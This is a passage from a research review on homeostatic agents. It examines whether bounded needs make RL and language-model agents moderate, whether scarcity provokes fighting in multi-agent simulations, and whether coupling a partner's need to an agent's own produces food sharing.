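The satiation argument depends on agents with bounded needs behaving as though their needs were bounded. Pihlakas tested this on a grid with an open area of 5 by 5 squares. In the homeostasis tasks, the agent can observe its internal levels and loses points for having too little or too much food or drink. He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three kinds of neural network. Each agent trained for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps, and he repeated this process 100 times. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one practice episode and one test episode per task. For comparison, he also ran a random agent and one that followed handwritten rules.

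The table gives average scores on maps that changed from episode to episode. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Agents | Random moves | Best trained learner | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food that regrows | 1 | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food homeostasis | 1 | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | 1 | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
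| Food sharing | 2 | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The learners that did well with unlimited reward did no better than chance once they could eat or drink too much. Their average scores don't show whether they overate or starved. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one, and two of the A2C networks got the same pair of scores when the map stayed fixed. The simplest explanation is that these agents ate and drank nothing. If so, they neglected their needs rather than overeating, which would leave plenty of food for a rival.

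The task with regrowing food has no setpoint. Food spreads over the map when an agent leaves it alone and stops growing if the agent eats it all. Pihlakas explains that the random agent scored highest because it was slow to find food, which gave the food time to spread. An agent that always wants more can therefore ruin its own food supply even without competitors.

Averages also hide rare, severe failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN agents did very well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. He doesn't report how much of the time any agent kept its levels within bounds, which is the most important figure for assessing the satiation argument.

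### When language models lose track of a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid in *BioBlue*. At each step, they told a language model its current internal level and its reward, then asked how many units to consume. The supply was unlimited, small random changes pushed the level up or down, and deviations within a narrow range of the target carried no penalty. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in single-agent runs, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each task.

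With one level to regulate, both models mostly kept it near its target, and the few failures didn't run out of control. GPT-4o mini was one of these models, so its failure to beat chance on the grid looks less like an inability to understand "enough". On the grid, it also had to navigate, and it no longer saw its rewards in the test episode.

With two independent levels, both models often started well and then let one level climb far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount by five, with occasional interruptions. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. In another run, it regulated both levels for about forty steps before one began to drift, ending 227 above its target. Some runs succeeded to the end, but Pihlakas and colleagues say that once a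 model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover.

They show individual runs instead of an overall failure rate because failures begin at different steps, either of the two levels may run away, and successful runs would partly mask the failed ones in an average. These are good reasons not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the runs in which a level left its bounds. Without that count, it's hard to say how common the problem is.

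A related task replaced the targets with two goods, each of which earned less additional reward as its total grew. The model could harvest a combined 10 units per step, so its best strategy was to keep the totals roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first split its harvest between the goods, but from step 11 onwards it harvested only the first and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods improved performance, though some runs still failed. Diminishing rewards were therefore not enough to produce moderation, although they should favour it even without a setpoint.

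Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, but stress that their results describe behaviour and don't establish its cause. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Their training may have combined separate objectives linearly, which makes it acceptable to pursue one and neglect the rest. Or they may imitate their own recent actions. The run in which the amounts rose in steps of five fits imitation better than maximisation, because the instructions didn't cap consumption and a maximising model could have requested thousands of units at once. Other runs, in which a model used only the amounts 0 and 7 or cycled through 2, 3 and 4, also look like habit.

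An agent that consumes 325 units when it needs only a handful would harm others sharing its food supply about as much as an agent built to want more. Both models date from 2024, however, and newer ones may regulate themselves better.

### Two agents and one source of food

Of these tasks, only food sharing involves a second agent. The grid has one food tile, which never runs out, but only one agent can eat from it at a time. An agent that stays on the tile starves its partner, and the positive score of the handwritten rules suggests two agents can do well by taking turns. On changing maps, the trained learners did about as badly as random agents. On a fixed map, the DQN agents improved, and so did PPO with one of its three kinds of network, but the other learners did slightly worse. The best learner, a PPO agent that didn't share its network with its partner, scored −3.64, compared with 48.50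 for the rules. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35, but in a single test episode.

Even a high score here would be weak evidence about satiation. In this task, the environment penalises hunger but not overeating, and it gives points for food, so a full agent still gains by staying on the tile. It also rewards an agent whenever its partner eats, so an agent may move aside for that reward rather than because it is full. A direct test would remove both rewards and run the task with and without a penalty for overeating, to see whether agents that can be satisfied leave the tile sooner.

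## Does scarcity make agents with energy needs fight?

Agents have learned to fight over scarce food in several experiments, but in the clearest cases the agents had no energy needs. They earned points for eating, and going without food did them no harm. Agents that can starve have behaved in more varied ways, and some have learned to avoid each other or to spare their prey.

### Fighting for points

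In the apple game, Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a player hit by the beam stayed out of the game. Over 40 million training steps, agents became aggressive where apples were scarce and a hit could keep the victim out of the game. When training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more. If apples reappear immediately, both players can keep eating and firing only wastes steps.

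Fighting also appeared in much larger groups. *MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents software that can run up to a million learning agents on one machine. In its Gathering task, where food was limited, agents could earn reward directly by eating or kill other agents to keep the food for themselves. They learned to rush to the food, and when two came close, each tried to kill the other. The paper is a short demonstration with no count of the killings and no comparison with a world where food was plentiful, so it doesn't show that scarcity made the agents fight.

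A year later, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the task in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* and compared two population sizes. Their Survivor task puts 160 pieces of food in the middle of a grid and lasts 200 steps. An agent can move, turn or attack a neighbour. It earns 5 points for a piece of food and 1 point for joining others in an attack. It loses 0.01 points per step, 0.1 for attacking alone and 1 for dying.

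In a population of 230, the agents gathered food and, according to the paper, did not kill each other. In a population of 630, agents near the food rushed towards it, while those further away formed groups and attacked. On average, 3 of the 230 agents (about 1 per cent) died in a game, compared with 140 of the 630 (22 per cent). The rules include no starvation, so the deaths presumably came from attacks. The paper's text gives the smaller population as 225, but its table of results lists 227 survivors, so the table's figure of 230 must be right.

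Food was short in both populations, at 0.7 pieces per agent in the smaller and 0.25 in the larger. The larger one probably also gave each agent more neighbours to attack, so the result could reflect crowding as much as food scarcity. The reward for group attacks is also a problem, because an agent with no food in sight loses a little by waiting and gains a point by joining an attack, whatever the food supply.

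The smaller population seems to have attacked too, judging by its scores. Khan and colleagues report an average reward of 946 for the 230 agents, up from −1,530 before training. These must be totals for the whole population, because a single agent can lose at most 23 points in a game. All the food is worth 800 points, and if games ran for the full 200 steps, the survivors lost about 450 in step penalties. Group attacks must then have earned the population about 600. The smaller population may therefore have been less deadly but not peaceful.

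Khan and colleagues trained one policy for all the agents to raise the sum of their rewards, so the agents were not entirely selfish. An attack could be worthwhile if the other agents gained more than the victim lost.

### Attacks that refill the store

An agent that can starve has another reason to attack if its victim carries something it needs. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes such a world, modelled on online games in which many players share one map. Each agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. Food and water both fall by 1 per tick, the game's unit of time. An agent loses 1 health per tick when it has no food and another 1 when it has no water, and it dies when its health reaches zero. An agent that neither eats nor drinks therefore lasts about 37 ticks, and one that drinks but does not eat lasts about 42.

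Stepping onto a forest tile restores 5 food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing at each tick. Regrowth takes 40 ticks on average, so feeding one agent requires about eight forest tiles, even if the agent harvests each tile as soon as it regrows. Standing next to water restores 5 water, and the water never runs out.

Each tick, an agent can move one tile and make one attack. A close-range hit does 10 damage, enough to kill a healthy agent. Weaker attacks work at a distance, and one of them freezes the target for two ticks. Every point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A single close-range kill can therefore supply ten ticks' worth of both, and it removes a competitor. Either effect can help the attacker live longer, and an agent earns 1 point for every tick it stays alive.

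Suarez and colleagues kept the rate of need fixed and varied the maximum number of agents between 16, 32, 64 and 128. On a fixed map, larger populations explored more area because agents spread out to avoid competition. When several populations learned separately, they tended to settle in different regions. When the researchers merged populations that had trained apart, those from settings with more agents survived better. Those settings also had more separately trained populations, so either difference could have caused the improvement.

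The paper doesn't report attack rates by population size, so its results show how agents responded to crowding but not whether crowding made them more violent. When combat was allowed, populations that had trained with it beat those that had only foraged. However, the program always chose the agent with the lowest health as the target, so attackers had to learn only how to attack and where to stand. The designers had also made close-range attacks very strong, which taught agents to keep their distance. The paper acknowledges that its exploration maps come from settings where contact with other agents was unfavourable. Spreading out is a sensible response to scarcity under those conditions, but agents on a smaller map, or with safer attacks, might learn something else.

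Stealing does not necessarily lower a group's chances of survival. In boxingbytes' *Building a minimal multi agent society*, a personal blog post from November 2025, four agents each lose 1 health point per step from a maximum of 100. A meal restores 20 points, but an agent must put food in its inventory before eating it, and another agent facing it can take the entire inventory. The only reward is −1 for dying. The agents learned to survive, and average survival was longer when there was more stealing.

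The author suggests that theft may help feed a starving agent. This is plausible, but the post doesn't report how hungry the thieves and victims were. The training runs were also very unstable, and food grew back at the same rate however much the agents took. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about scarcity, though it is a reason to record who needed the stolen food before treating every theft as harm.

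### Starving predators that spare their prey

Restraint is harder to learn than avoidance, because an agent must leave food that it could eat now and a rival may take. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues studied this problem in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using predators that hunt prey in a simulated pool. The prey reproduce when no predator is near, up to a limit of eleven. If the predators catch them all, no more appear, just as apples stopped growing back on a stripped field in the study by Perolat and colleagues.

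Each predator starts with a survival time that runs down, and every catch adds a fixed amount to it. This is a true internal reserve, but it isn't among the predator's listed observations, which are its own orientation, the walls and the other animals. The predator therefore can't hunt harder when it is close to starving or rest when it is safe. It earns 10 points per catch, divided among the predators close enough to share it, and nothing for staying alive, so starvation reduces its total reward only by ending its chances to earn more.

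In a setting with at most six prey, two predators that trained independently at first couldn't hunt, then caught everything, and finally kept a herd of about two prey alive. They also began to alternate between waiting and moving fast, which suggests they were pausing to let the herd recover. Ritz and colleagues think each predator learned to treat the loss of the last prey as equally bad no matter which predator caught it.

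The researchers then varied the number of prey at the start (2, 5 or 10) and the initial survival time (200 to 2,000 steps). They counted an episode as successful herding if it ended with one to ten prey alive. With two prey, the predators herded best when the initial survival time was long and not at all when it was short. With more prey, the best survival time varied. So predators could learn restraint under the threat of starvation, but not when food and time were both very short.

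The hungriest predators may not have chosen to be greedy, since a predator that starves within a few hundred steps has little chance to discover that the herd will grow if it waits. The paper suggests that starvation may also have hindered learning in a related test, where slow predators had to catch prey that could easily escape. With only 500 steps of initial survival time, the slowest predators failed in about nine episodes out of ten. They made very few catches, nearly all with both predators close by.

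The fastest predators in the same test allow a cleaner comparison because they never failed. With 500 steps of survival time, they made 27, 42 or 61 per cent of their catches together, depending on how large an area counted as sharing a catch. With 1,500 steps, they made 25, 37 or 54 per cent together. The shorter survival time did not increase greedy competition and may have slightly increased joint hunting, although Ritz and colleagues call the differences negligible and point to the ten prey available at the start.

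These predators could also attack by colliding with another predator while facing it, which stunned it for a number of steps. The researchers expected more stunning when prey were scarce, as in the apple game, but found no significant link. Predators made fewer catches when a partner was stunned, and they learned not to crash into each other. In the apple game, an agent can gather food just as well alone. The effect of scarcity on violence may depend on whether a rival is also useful for getting food.

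### Trade and tolerated theft at a campfire

Two agents can also relieve a shortage by exchanging different foods. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) places four agents on a grid with fruit on one side and greens on the other. The agents can move, pick food up and put down half a unit at a time, but they cannot attack each other or take food another agent is carrying. At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it has. It earns 1 point for eating both and 0.1 for eating only one, plus a bonus for newly gathered food.

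The food an agent carries runs down at a fixed rate, but it isn't an internal reserve. An agent that runs out loses no health and can't die; it only stops earning reward from eating. The strongest pressure in this environment is darkness. Agents lose up to 10 points per step when they are away from the campfire at night, so they rarely have time to collect both foods themselves.

For tens of thousands of training rounds, the agents gathered food by day and sat by the fire at night without trading. In four of five main trials, they then split into pairs and began to exchange. Each partner put down half a unit of food, then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. Half a unit lasts five steps, so each agent gains about 4.5 points from an exchange, while an agent that is cheated loses only 0.5. Even so, when the experimenters took control of one agent and tried to cheat its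 partner, the partner always took its food back.

In the fifth trial, the agents behaved in a way that Garbus and Pollack compare to tolerated theft, the anthropological term for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending. One agent left some greens for a second agent, which moved away to collect them, and the first agent then traded undisturbed with a third. When the experimenters stopped the first agent from leaving the greens, the second got in the way of the trade. The agents had no attack action, but they could still harm each other by obstructing trades, and they could prevent this by giving up some food.

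Agents traded less when food was too scarce or too plentiful. Garbus and Pollack explain that agents with too little food eat it before they can trade, while agents with too much have leftovers from the day before and no longer need a partner. When one food was more plentiful than the other, agents with the plentiful food at first gave some away for nothing, since they could never have eaten it all. The penalty for being in the dark at night mattered at least as much as the food supply. With a penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out to gather both foods and exchanged less. With no penalty, they gave away some spare food but got almost nothing in return. Trade depended on agents meeting the same partners night after night, and Garbus and Pollack didn't test whether a stronger need for food would have the same effect.

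### Four meals for four floors

*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, 2025), a master's thesis, gave agents both a true reserve and a direct conflict over food. Four agents live on the four floors of a tower, and a platform with 4 units of food starts at the top and moves down. Each agent can eat 0, 1 or 2 units before the platform moves on, and it needs 1 per round to survive. Hunger rises every round and falls when an agent eats, and an agent dies if its hunger reaches the maximum. The agents then move to random floors, so one that overeats at the top may be at the bottom next time.

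The tower's food supply exactly matches what the agents need, so nobody has to starve, but any agent that takes 2 units leaves too little for the others. The reward encourages agents to eat more than their bodies need, because they earn 1 point per unit eaten, however hungry they are. An agent that dies loses 1 point.

Chen measured the share of agents that chose to eat no more than 1 unit. Under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, this share fluctuated between 30 and 70 per cent. It settled lower under a second standard method. An agent choosing at random among the three actions would eat no more than 1 unit two times out of three, so the agents don't seem to have learned restraint under either method.

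Chen's own method kept the share close to 90 per cent, but much of that restraint was written into its rules. An agent eats 1 unit if it trusts the agent above and isn't close to starving. It eats 2 if its trust is very low or if its hunger passes 80 per cent of the fatal level, whatever its neighbours have done. In between, it explores. Trust rises when the agent above leaves more food. Agents became moderate again after Chen had forced them to be greedy for up to 2,000 episodes, which shows that the trust rules are robust to a bad start but not that agents with energy needs will discover moderation on their own.

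### What the experimenters changed

None of these experiments with trained agents reports changing how much food an agent needs per step and comparing the results.

| Experiment | Internal reserve | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Apple game, Leibo and colleagues | None | Apple supply, time out of the game after a hit |
| Gathering, Zheng and colleagues | None | No comparison reported |
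| Survivor, Khan and colleagues | None | Number of agents |
| Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues | Food, water and health | Number of agents and of separate populations, combat |
| Predators, Ritz and colleagues | Survival time | Starting prey, initial survival time, conditions of the hunt |
| Campfire, Garbus and Pollack | None, only carried food | Night penalty, mix of foods |
| Tower, Chen | Hunger | Learning method, early greed, trust settings |
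| Stealing game, boxingbytes | Health | No comparison reported |

The predator study comes closest to varying metabolic need, but it varies the initial survival time, which is the size of the starting reserve. A larger reserve makes predators less vulnerable to running out of energy, but it doesn't change how fast the reserve falls or how much a catch restores.

The work from 2025 does not settle whether scarcity makes agents with energy needs fight. The tower and the stealing game have true reserves, but each holds supply and need constant. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes a game in which agents gather food and water, can fight, and again lose health at a fixed rate, one point per step. It predicts that when food is plentiful, agents will cooperate with anyone who shares at least one of their genes, and that when food is scarce, they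 may help only closer relatives.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) varies the food that each language-model agent uses per turn, from 2 to 7 units. Hansen and colleagues, also using language-model agents, halved the supply of paid work and found that some agents became more efficient.

Adding agents is a poor substitute for raising each agent's need. If an experimenter doubles the population of Neural MMO on the same map, the scarcity ratio halves and each agent has more neighbours to fight or avoid, but a full store still lasts 32 ticks. Doubling each agent's need also halves the ratio, but the number of neighbours stays the same, a full store lasts only 16 ticks, and the food from a close-range kill lasts 5 ticks instead of 10. More fighting could therefore come from more frequent meetings in the first case and from the shorter time to starvation in the second.

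## Do agents share food when a partner's need is counted as their own?

Yoshida and Man found that agents learned to feed a partner when its need counted half as much as their own, but let it starve when they could only see its hunger. In two of their three worlds, one agent controls all the food and its partner can give nothing back, whereas the traders at the campfire each had something to offer. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), a workshop paper, first described the three worlds. Their 2025 paper repeats those experiments and adds one in which an agent has to work out its partner's need from the partner's outward expression.

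### Monkeys on either side of a mesh

The layout of the first world comes from a study of brown capuchin monkeys. In *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins* (1997), Frans de Waal put two adults in a chamber divided by mesh and gave one cucumber for 20 minutes, then the other apple for 20 minutes. The monkey without food could reach through the mesh. Among females, the more food one let her partner have in the first half, the more she got back in the second.

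In *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, de Waal (2000) reports that active giving made up only 0.3 per cent of transfers in records of 9,896 food interactions. Usually two monkeys sat side by side while one took pieces that the other was holding or had dropped. They had as much water and monkey chow as they wanted, so neither was starving, and the owner of the food generally ate most of it. De Waal tested 16 pairs of females six times each and found that a female shared more on days when her partner had been more generous than usual. He thinks one monkey's tolerance encourages the other's, without either keeping count of the food exchanged.

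*Giving is self-rewarding for monkeys* (de Waal, Leimgruber and Greenberg, 2008) reports a later choice test in which eight female capuchins systematically preferred an option that rewarded both the chooser and a partner to one that rewarded only the chooser. The chooser got a reward either way, so this is weaker evidence of generosity than giving up a meal would be.

The simulation keeps the mesh but leaves out most of what the capuchins did. The agent with the food, called the possessor, must pass it to the partner. The partner has no actions, so it can't reach for food or return a favour, and it runs out of energy if the possessor never feeds it. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about why capuchins share, but it tests what an agent's reward must include for the agent to give food away.

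### When does passing a meal pay?

Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, a High agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, and it then stays Low until it gets food. The possessor has one meal at every step, which it can eat or pass to its partner. Whichever agent gets the meal is High at the next step. The episode ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row.

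The drive here is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set the desirability of High at 0.95 and of Low at 0.05, so the drive is about 0.05 when an agent is High and 3.0 when it is Low. Falling from High to Low therefore subtracts 2.94 from the agent's reward, and returning to High adds 2.94.

With coupled need, the possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner,

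with w = 0.5. A one-step calculation, which is not in Yoshida and Man's papers, shows what this does. Suppose the possessor is High and its partner is Low. If the possessor eats, it is sure to stay High, and its partner stays Low. If it passes the meal, it runs a 10 per cent risk of losing 2.94 points, and its partner's drive falls by 2.94. Passing pays if w × 2.94 is greater than 0.1 × 2.94, which means w above 0.1. If both are Low, the meal lifts one of them by 2.94 for certain, and passing pays only if w is above 1.

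| Possessor | Partner | Passing pays if w is above | Choice at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.1 | Pass |
| Low | Low | 1 | Eat |
| High | High | 1 | Eat |
| Low | High | 10 | Eat |

When an agent with w = 0.5 and its partner are both hungry, the agent feeds itself first and then its partner. Neither stays Low for more than a few steps, so the episode never ends in starvation.

Passing is even more attractive over a longer horizon, because a possessor that becomes Low can eat at the next step, while one meal keeps its partner High for ten steps on average. Over a long episode with γ = 0.99, feeding a Low partner increases the possessor's expected return once w exceeds about 0.01. The experiment used w = 0.5, roughly fifty times that threshold, so it shows that strong coupling leads to sharing but not how weak the coupling could be.

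Food is also plentiful. Each agent needs about one meal every ten steps and the possessor has one every step, which gives a scarcity ratio of about 5. A possessor that ignores its partner still eats every meal, because each one removes a small risk of becoming hungry. This is also the motive for keeping a surplus in the example of the unreliable food patches.

### What the possessors learned

Yoshida and Man trained possessors in four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the first, the possessor observed and acted on only its own need. In the second, it could also observe the partner's energy. In the third, the partner's need was coupled to its own but hidden, and in the fourth, it was coupled and visible.

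Possessors that counted only their own need rarely passed food, and their episodes got no longer with training. If a possessor never passes food, the partner lasts 10 steps if it starts Low and about 20 if it starts High. Observing the partner's energy made little difference. Both kinds of coupled possessor sustained both agents for long episodes, up to a maximum of 2,000 steps.

The two coupled conditions differed in how the possessor shared. A possessor that can't see its partner has to guess when to help. By the same one-step calculation, it should pass food once the chance that its partner is Low exceeds about 11 per cent. This happens two steps after the partner was last known to be High, so the possessor should pass about every third step. The trained agents did pass often, and Yoshida and Man conclude that the agents had learned to oversupply the partner. Oversupply does no harm in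 this environment, because a High agent that receives food stays High.

Coupled possessors that could also see the partner's energy were more likely to pass food when that energy was Low. Seeing the partner's energy did not increase sharing without coupling.

A study of capuchins gives a partial parallel. In *Food-related tolerance in capuchin monkeys* (Hattori, Leimgruber and colleagues, 2012), a female watched her partner for ten minutes and then received apple that the partner could take through the mesh. Across 12 pairs, partners took food an average of 2.25 times if she had seen them eat and 5.08 times if they had eaten out of her view. If they had not eaten, the average was 6.08, whether or not she had been able to see them.

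The female may have recognised that a partner who had just eaten needed less, or seeing the partner eat may have made her more competitive. Hattori and colleagues found no significant change in aggression or in how fast the females collected food, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. These monkeys already let partners take some food, so the study can't show how seeing a partner eat would affect an animal with no tendency to share.

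### Carrying a meal, and rescuing a partner

In the second world, the partner is stuck at the left end of a strip of five positions, and the food is at the right end. To feed the partner, the possessor has to pick up food, move left four times and pass it. This takes ten steps, including the walk back, while the possessor can feed itself in two by picking up food and eating it.

Under the energy budget described earlier, a meal restores 0.1 units and lasts an agent about 33 steps. Keeping both agents fed would take the possessor 12 of those 33 steps, and the food source never seems to run out. An uncoupled possessor would therefore give up very little by helping, but its reward gives it no reason to make the journey, so behaviour that looks selfish is closer to indifference.

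The drive in this world is the square of the energy level, so whether eating or passing earns more depends on how hungry each agent is. Suppose the possessor, holding a meal next to its partner, is a units below the setpoint and the partner is b units below. At w = 0.5, passing earns more immediately if b is greater than 2a − 0.05. On immediate reward alone, the possessor therefore gives up the meal only if its partner is nearly twice as far from the setpoint, even though the possessor can soon fetch another.

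Again, possessors helped only when the partner's need was coupled to their own. When they couldn't see the partner's energy, they fed it at widely varying energy levels, and its drive fluctuated more. Overfeeding also raises the drive, because it pushes energy above the setpoint.

The third world is an open field where both agents can move, carry food and pass it to each other when they are close together. Each loses 0.001 units of energy per step. While both can move, each has a 0.05 per cent chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. An injured agent therefore has 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends, unless its partner brings it food.

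A meal in the field restores 0.3 units in the 2024 paper but 0.1 in the 2025 paper, with no explanation for the change. The smaller meal makes rescue harder. One meal of 0.3 units gets an injured agent moving again at any time in the 300 steps, while one of 0.1 is enough only in the first 100. After that, the helper needs to bring two or three.

Agents in the field environment also cooperated only when their needs were coupled. Yoshida and Man illustrate one rescue, in which an agent collects food and returns to a partner that can't move, and the partner recovers. They measure joint survival there but don't count rescues, so it's unclear how often an agent that couldn't move got help in time.

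### Reading hunger from an expression

In these experiments, the possessor observes its partner's true energy level or receives a reward calculated from it. Animals can't directly access each other's energy levels. For the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man replaced the true value with an estimate inferred from the partner's outward expression, in the first world and on the strip.

Each agent has an expression, which consists of five numbers that a small neural network computes from the agent's energy. The network's parameters are random, fixed and the same for both agents. The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to predict energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression. With coupled need, the possessor's reward now uses an estimate of the partner's drive based on the decoded energy.

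The table gives average joint survival on the strip, in steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. "Raw" means the possessor observes the partner's five-number expression, and "decoded" means it observes the decoder's estimate of the partner's energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed need, raw | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observed need, decoded | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
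| Coupled need | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both, raw | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Both, decoded | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

With observed need alone, the pair survived about 333 steps, which is how long an unfed agent lasts if it starts at the setpoint, so the partner probably got almost no food. With coupling and a trained decoder, the pair lasted six to eight times as long. Adding observation to coupling raised the average further, but the intervals overlap, so the benefit is uncertain.

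Surprisingly, coupled pairs survived for more than a thousand steps on average even with an untrained decoder (last column), which turns the partner's expression into an arbitrary number. Training clearly helped in the conditions with both coupling and observation. With coupling alone, the difference between 2,147 and 1,628 is well within the uncertainty.

Yoshida and Man suspect that continuous energy levels cause the effect, because it didn't appear in the first world, and they call for more experiments. The effect may arise because a random decoder still responds to how far the partner is from its setpoint, which is 0 on the strip. The networks are built from units that output either zero or a value that rises linearly with their input. If the constants in such a network are small, energy levels further from 0 tend to produce larger outputs, whether positive or negative. The possessor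 squares the decoder's output to estimate the drive, so it would still estimate a greater need for a starving partner than for a full one.

On this account, an untrained decoder amounts to coupled need with a random weight. The weight would be large enough for the possessor to help in some runs but not in others, which fits the wide intervals. One test would be to measure how each random decoder responds to the partner's energy and compare that with survival in the same run.

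The setup makes the decoder's task easier. Both agents express a given energy level in exactly the same way, so the possessor can use its own expressions as a guide to its partner's energy. A partner with a different body would be harder to read. The expression is also involuntary, so the partner can't hide its hunger or exaggerate it to get more food. The decoder learns from the possessor's own states, so it has few examples of starvation if the possessor is always well fed.

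### Does a shared fate explain the helping?

The possessor might have a selfish reason to help, because its partner's death also ends its own episode. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020) describes a similar idea about human evolution, the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that cooperation grew out of collaboration that benefited everyone involved and didn't require altruism.

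But survival adds very little to the drive-reduction reward, so using it removes nearly all of that incentive. In the first world, a possessor that starts High and always eats gets zero reward at every step, and its partner's death does not lower this.

Passing food slightly lowers the possessor's expected return. The possessor has a 10 per cent chance of losing 2.94 points, which it can recover by eating at the next step. With γ = 0.99, this one-step delay makes the expected loss about 0.003 points per pass. The uncoupled possessor lets its partner die to avoid this loss.

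Suppose the possessor earned 1 point per step, with no coupling. If both agents start High and the possessor always eats, it can expect a return of about 18. If it keeps its partner alive, it can expect 100. It wouldn't need to observe the partner to do this, because alternating between eating and passing would prevent either agent from staying Low for ten steps in a row. For a possessor that can see when its partner is hungry, adding a thousandth of a point per step to the usual reward would make helping worthwhile.

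So a reward for survival should produce helping in the first world without any coupling, provided the learning algorithm finds the better policy. Yoshida and Man didn't test this condition. Their results show that observing a partner's need isn't enough to produce helping in agents rewarded only for reducing their own drives. The stronger claim in the 2025 abstract, that helping "arises only under homeostatic coupling", holds for the four conditions they compared.

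On the strip, a possessor rewarded for survival would help its partner less, and later, than a coupled possessor would. When the partner is at its setpoint, future starvation lowers a return of 100 by only about 3.5 points. When the partner is 50 steps from starving, the loss is about 60 points. A possessor rewarded only for the length of the episode could therefore leave its partner hungry most of the time and feed it just before it starved, whereas a coupled possessor has a reason to bring the partner back towards its setpoint. Joint survival could be equally long in both cases, so an experiment would also have to record the partner's drive.

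Under some survival rewards, a shared fate leads directly to coupled need. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward equal to the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving the next step. If the episode continues only when both agents survive, and their chances are independent, the chance of continuing is the product of the two. Its logarithm is a sum:

log(p_possessor · p_partner) = log p_possessor + log p_partner.

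The partner's chance of survival counts as much as the possessor's own, as though w were 1, without an added term for empathy. In Yoshida's experiment, the logarithm of the survival probability is minus the squared distance of the battery level from 60 per cent, divided by 1,000. This is a penalty on a squared drive, under which an agent can score higher by dying early.

There is some evidence that coupled agents help even without a shared fate. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) let the episode continue after the partner's death, and helping still appeared only with coupling.

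### Partners that can't refuse, repay or fight back

In the first world and on the strip, only the possessor learns. The partner's energy doesn't affect an uncoupled possessor's energy or reward, except by ending the episode, which barely changes the possessor's reward. Information about the partner therefore can't help the possessor get more reward. Yoshida and Man (2024) work through the possible state changes in the first world and likewise conclude that eating is always best for a self-interested possessor. It is almost mathematically certain that observing the partner's need won't lead to sharing there, and training mainly confirms this.

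The field is a better test because either agent may have an accident and need the other's help. An agent could learn to rescue its partner so that the partner can rescue it later. But with γ = 0.99, the agents' effective horizon is only about a hundred steps, and the chance of an accident in that time is about 5 per cent. Accidents also happen only while both agents can move, so an agent cannot be injured while its partner is disabled. Uncoupled agents therefore have little incentive to help, whatever they can observe.

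To make learning easier, Yoshida and Man had the two agents in the field share the weights of one neural network and learn from their combined experience. Because both agents therefore follow the same policy, one that learns to help never has a partner that accepts food and gives nothing back. It remains open whether coupled agents would keep helping a partner that learned separately, or one whose own drive was uncoupled.

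These agents can't attack or steal, so the experiments don't show whether coupling makes agents less aggressive. The formula suggests that at w = 0.5, agents could still have a reason to fight over food. When two agents are equally hungry, a meal would lower either one's drive by the same amount. An agent that took the meal from its partner would gain that full amount and lose half of it through the coupling. An agent that carries food across the strip to a starving partner would therefore still benefit from stealing from a partner only as hungry as itself.

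## Is a shared need more than a reward for helping?

Yoshida and Man's agents helped only when their own drive included their partner's drive, multiplied by a weight w. A sceptic could object that the designers rewarded the agents for helping and called the reward a shared need. As far as the reward is concerned, the algebra supports this objection. Sanyal tried to avoid it with an agent that doesn't learn from reward and scores only its own predicted state.

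### The same reward, written two ways

With coupled need, the reward for a step is the fall in the combined drive, which splits into two parts:

r = [D_own(t) − D_own(t+1)] + w · [D_partner(t) − D_partner(t+1)] = r_own + w · r_partner.

The agent therefore receives its own drive-reduction reward plus w times the one its partner would receive. In Yoshida and Man's first world, the possessor gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 points when it raises a hungry partner from Low to High. Training would run exactly the same if a programmer, without any reference to homeostasis, added 1.47 points to the possessor's reward for each such change and subtracted 1.47 when the partner became Low again. The learner receives only one number per step, so its behaviour could not show which description the programmer had in mind.

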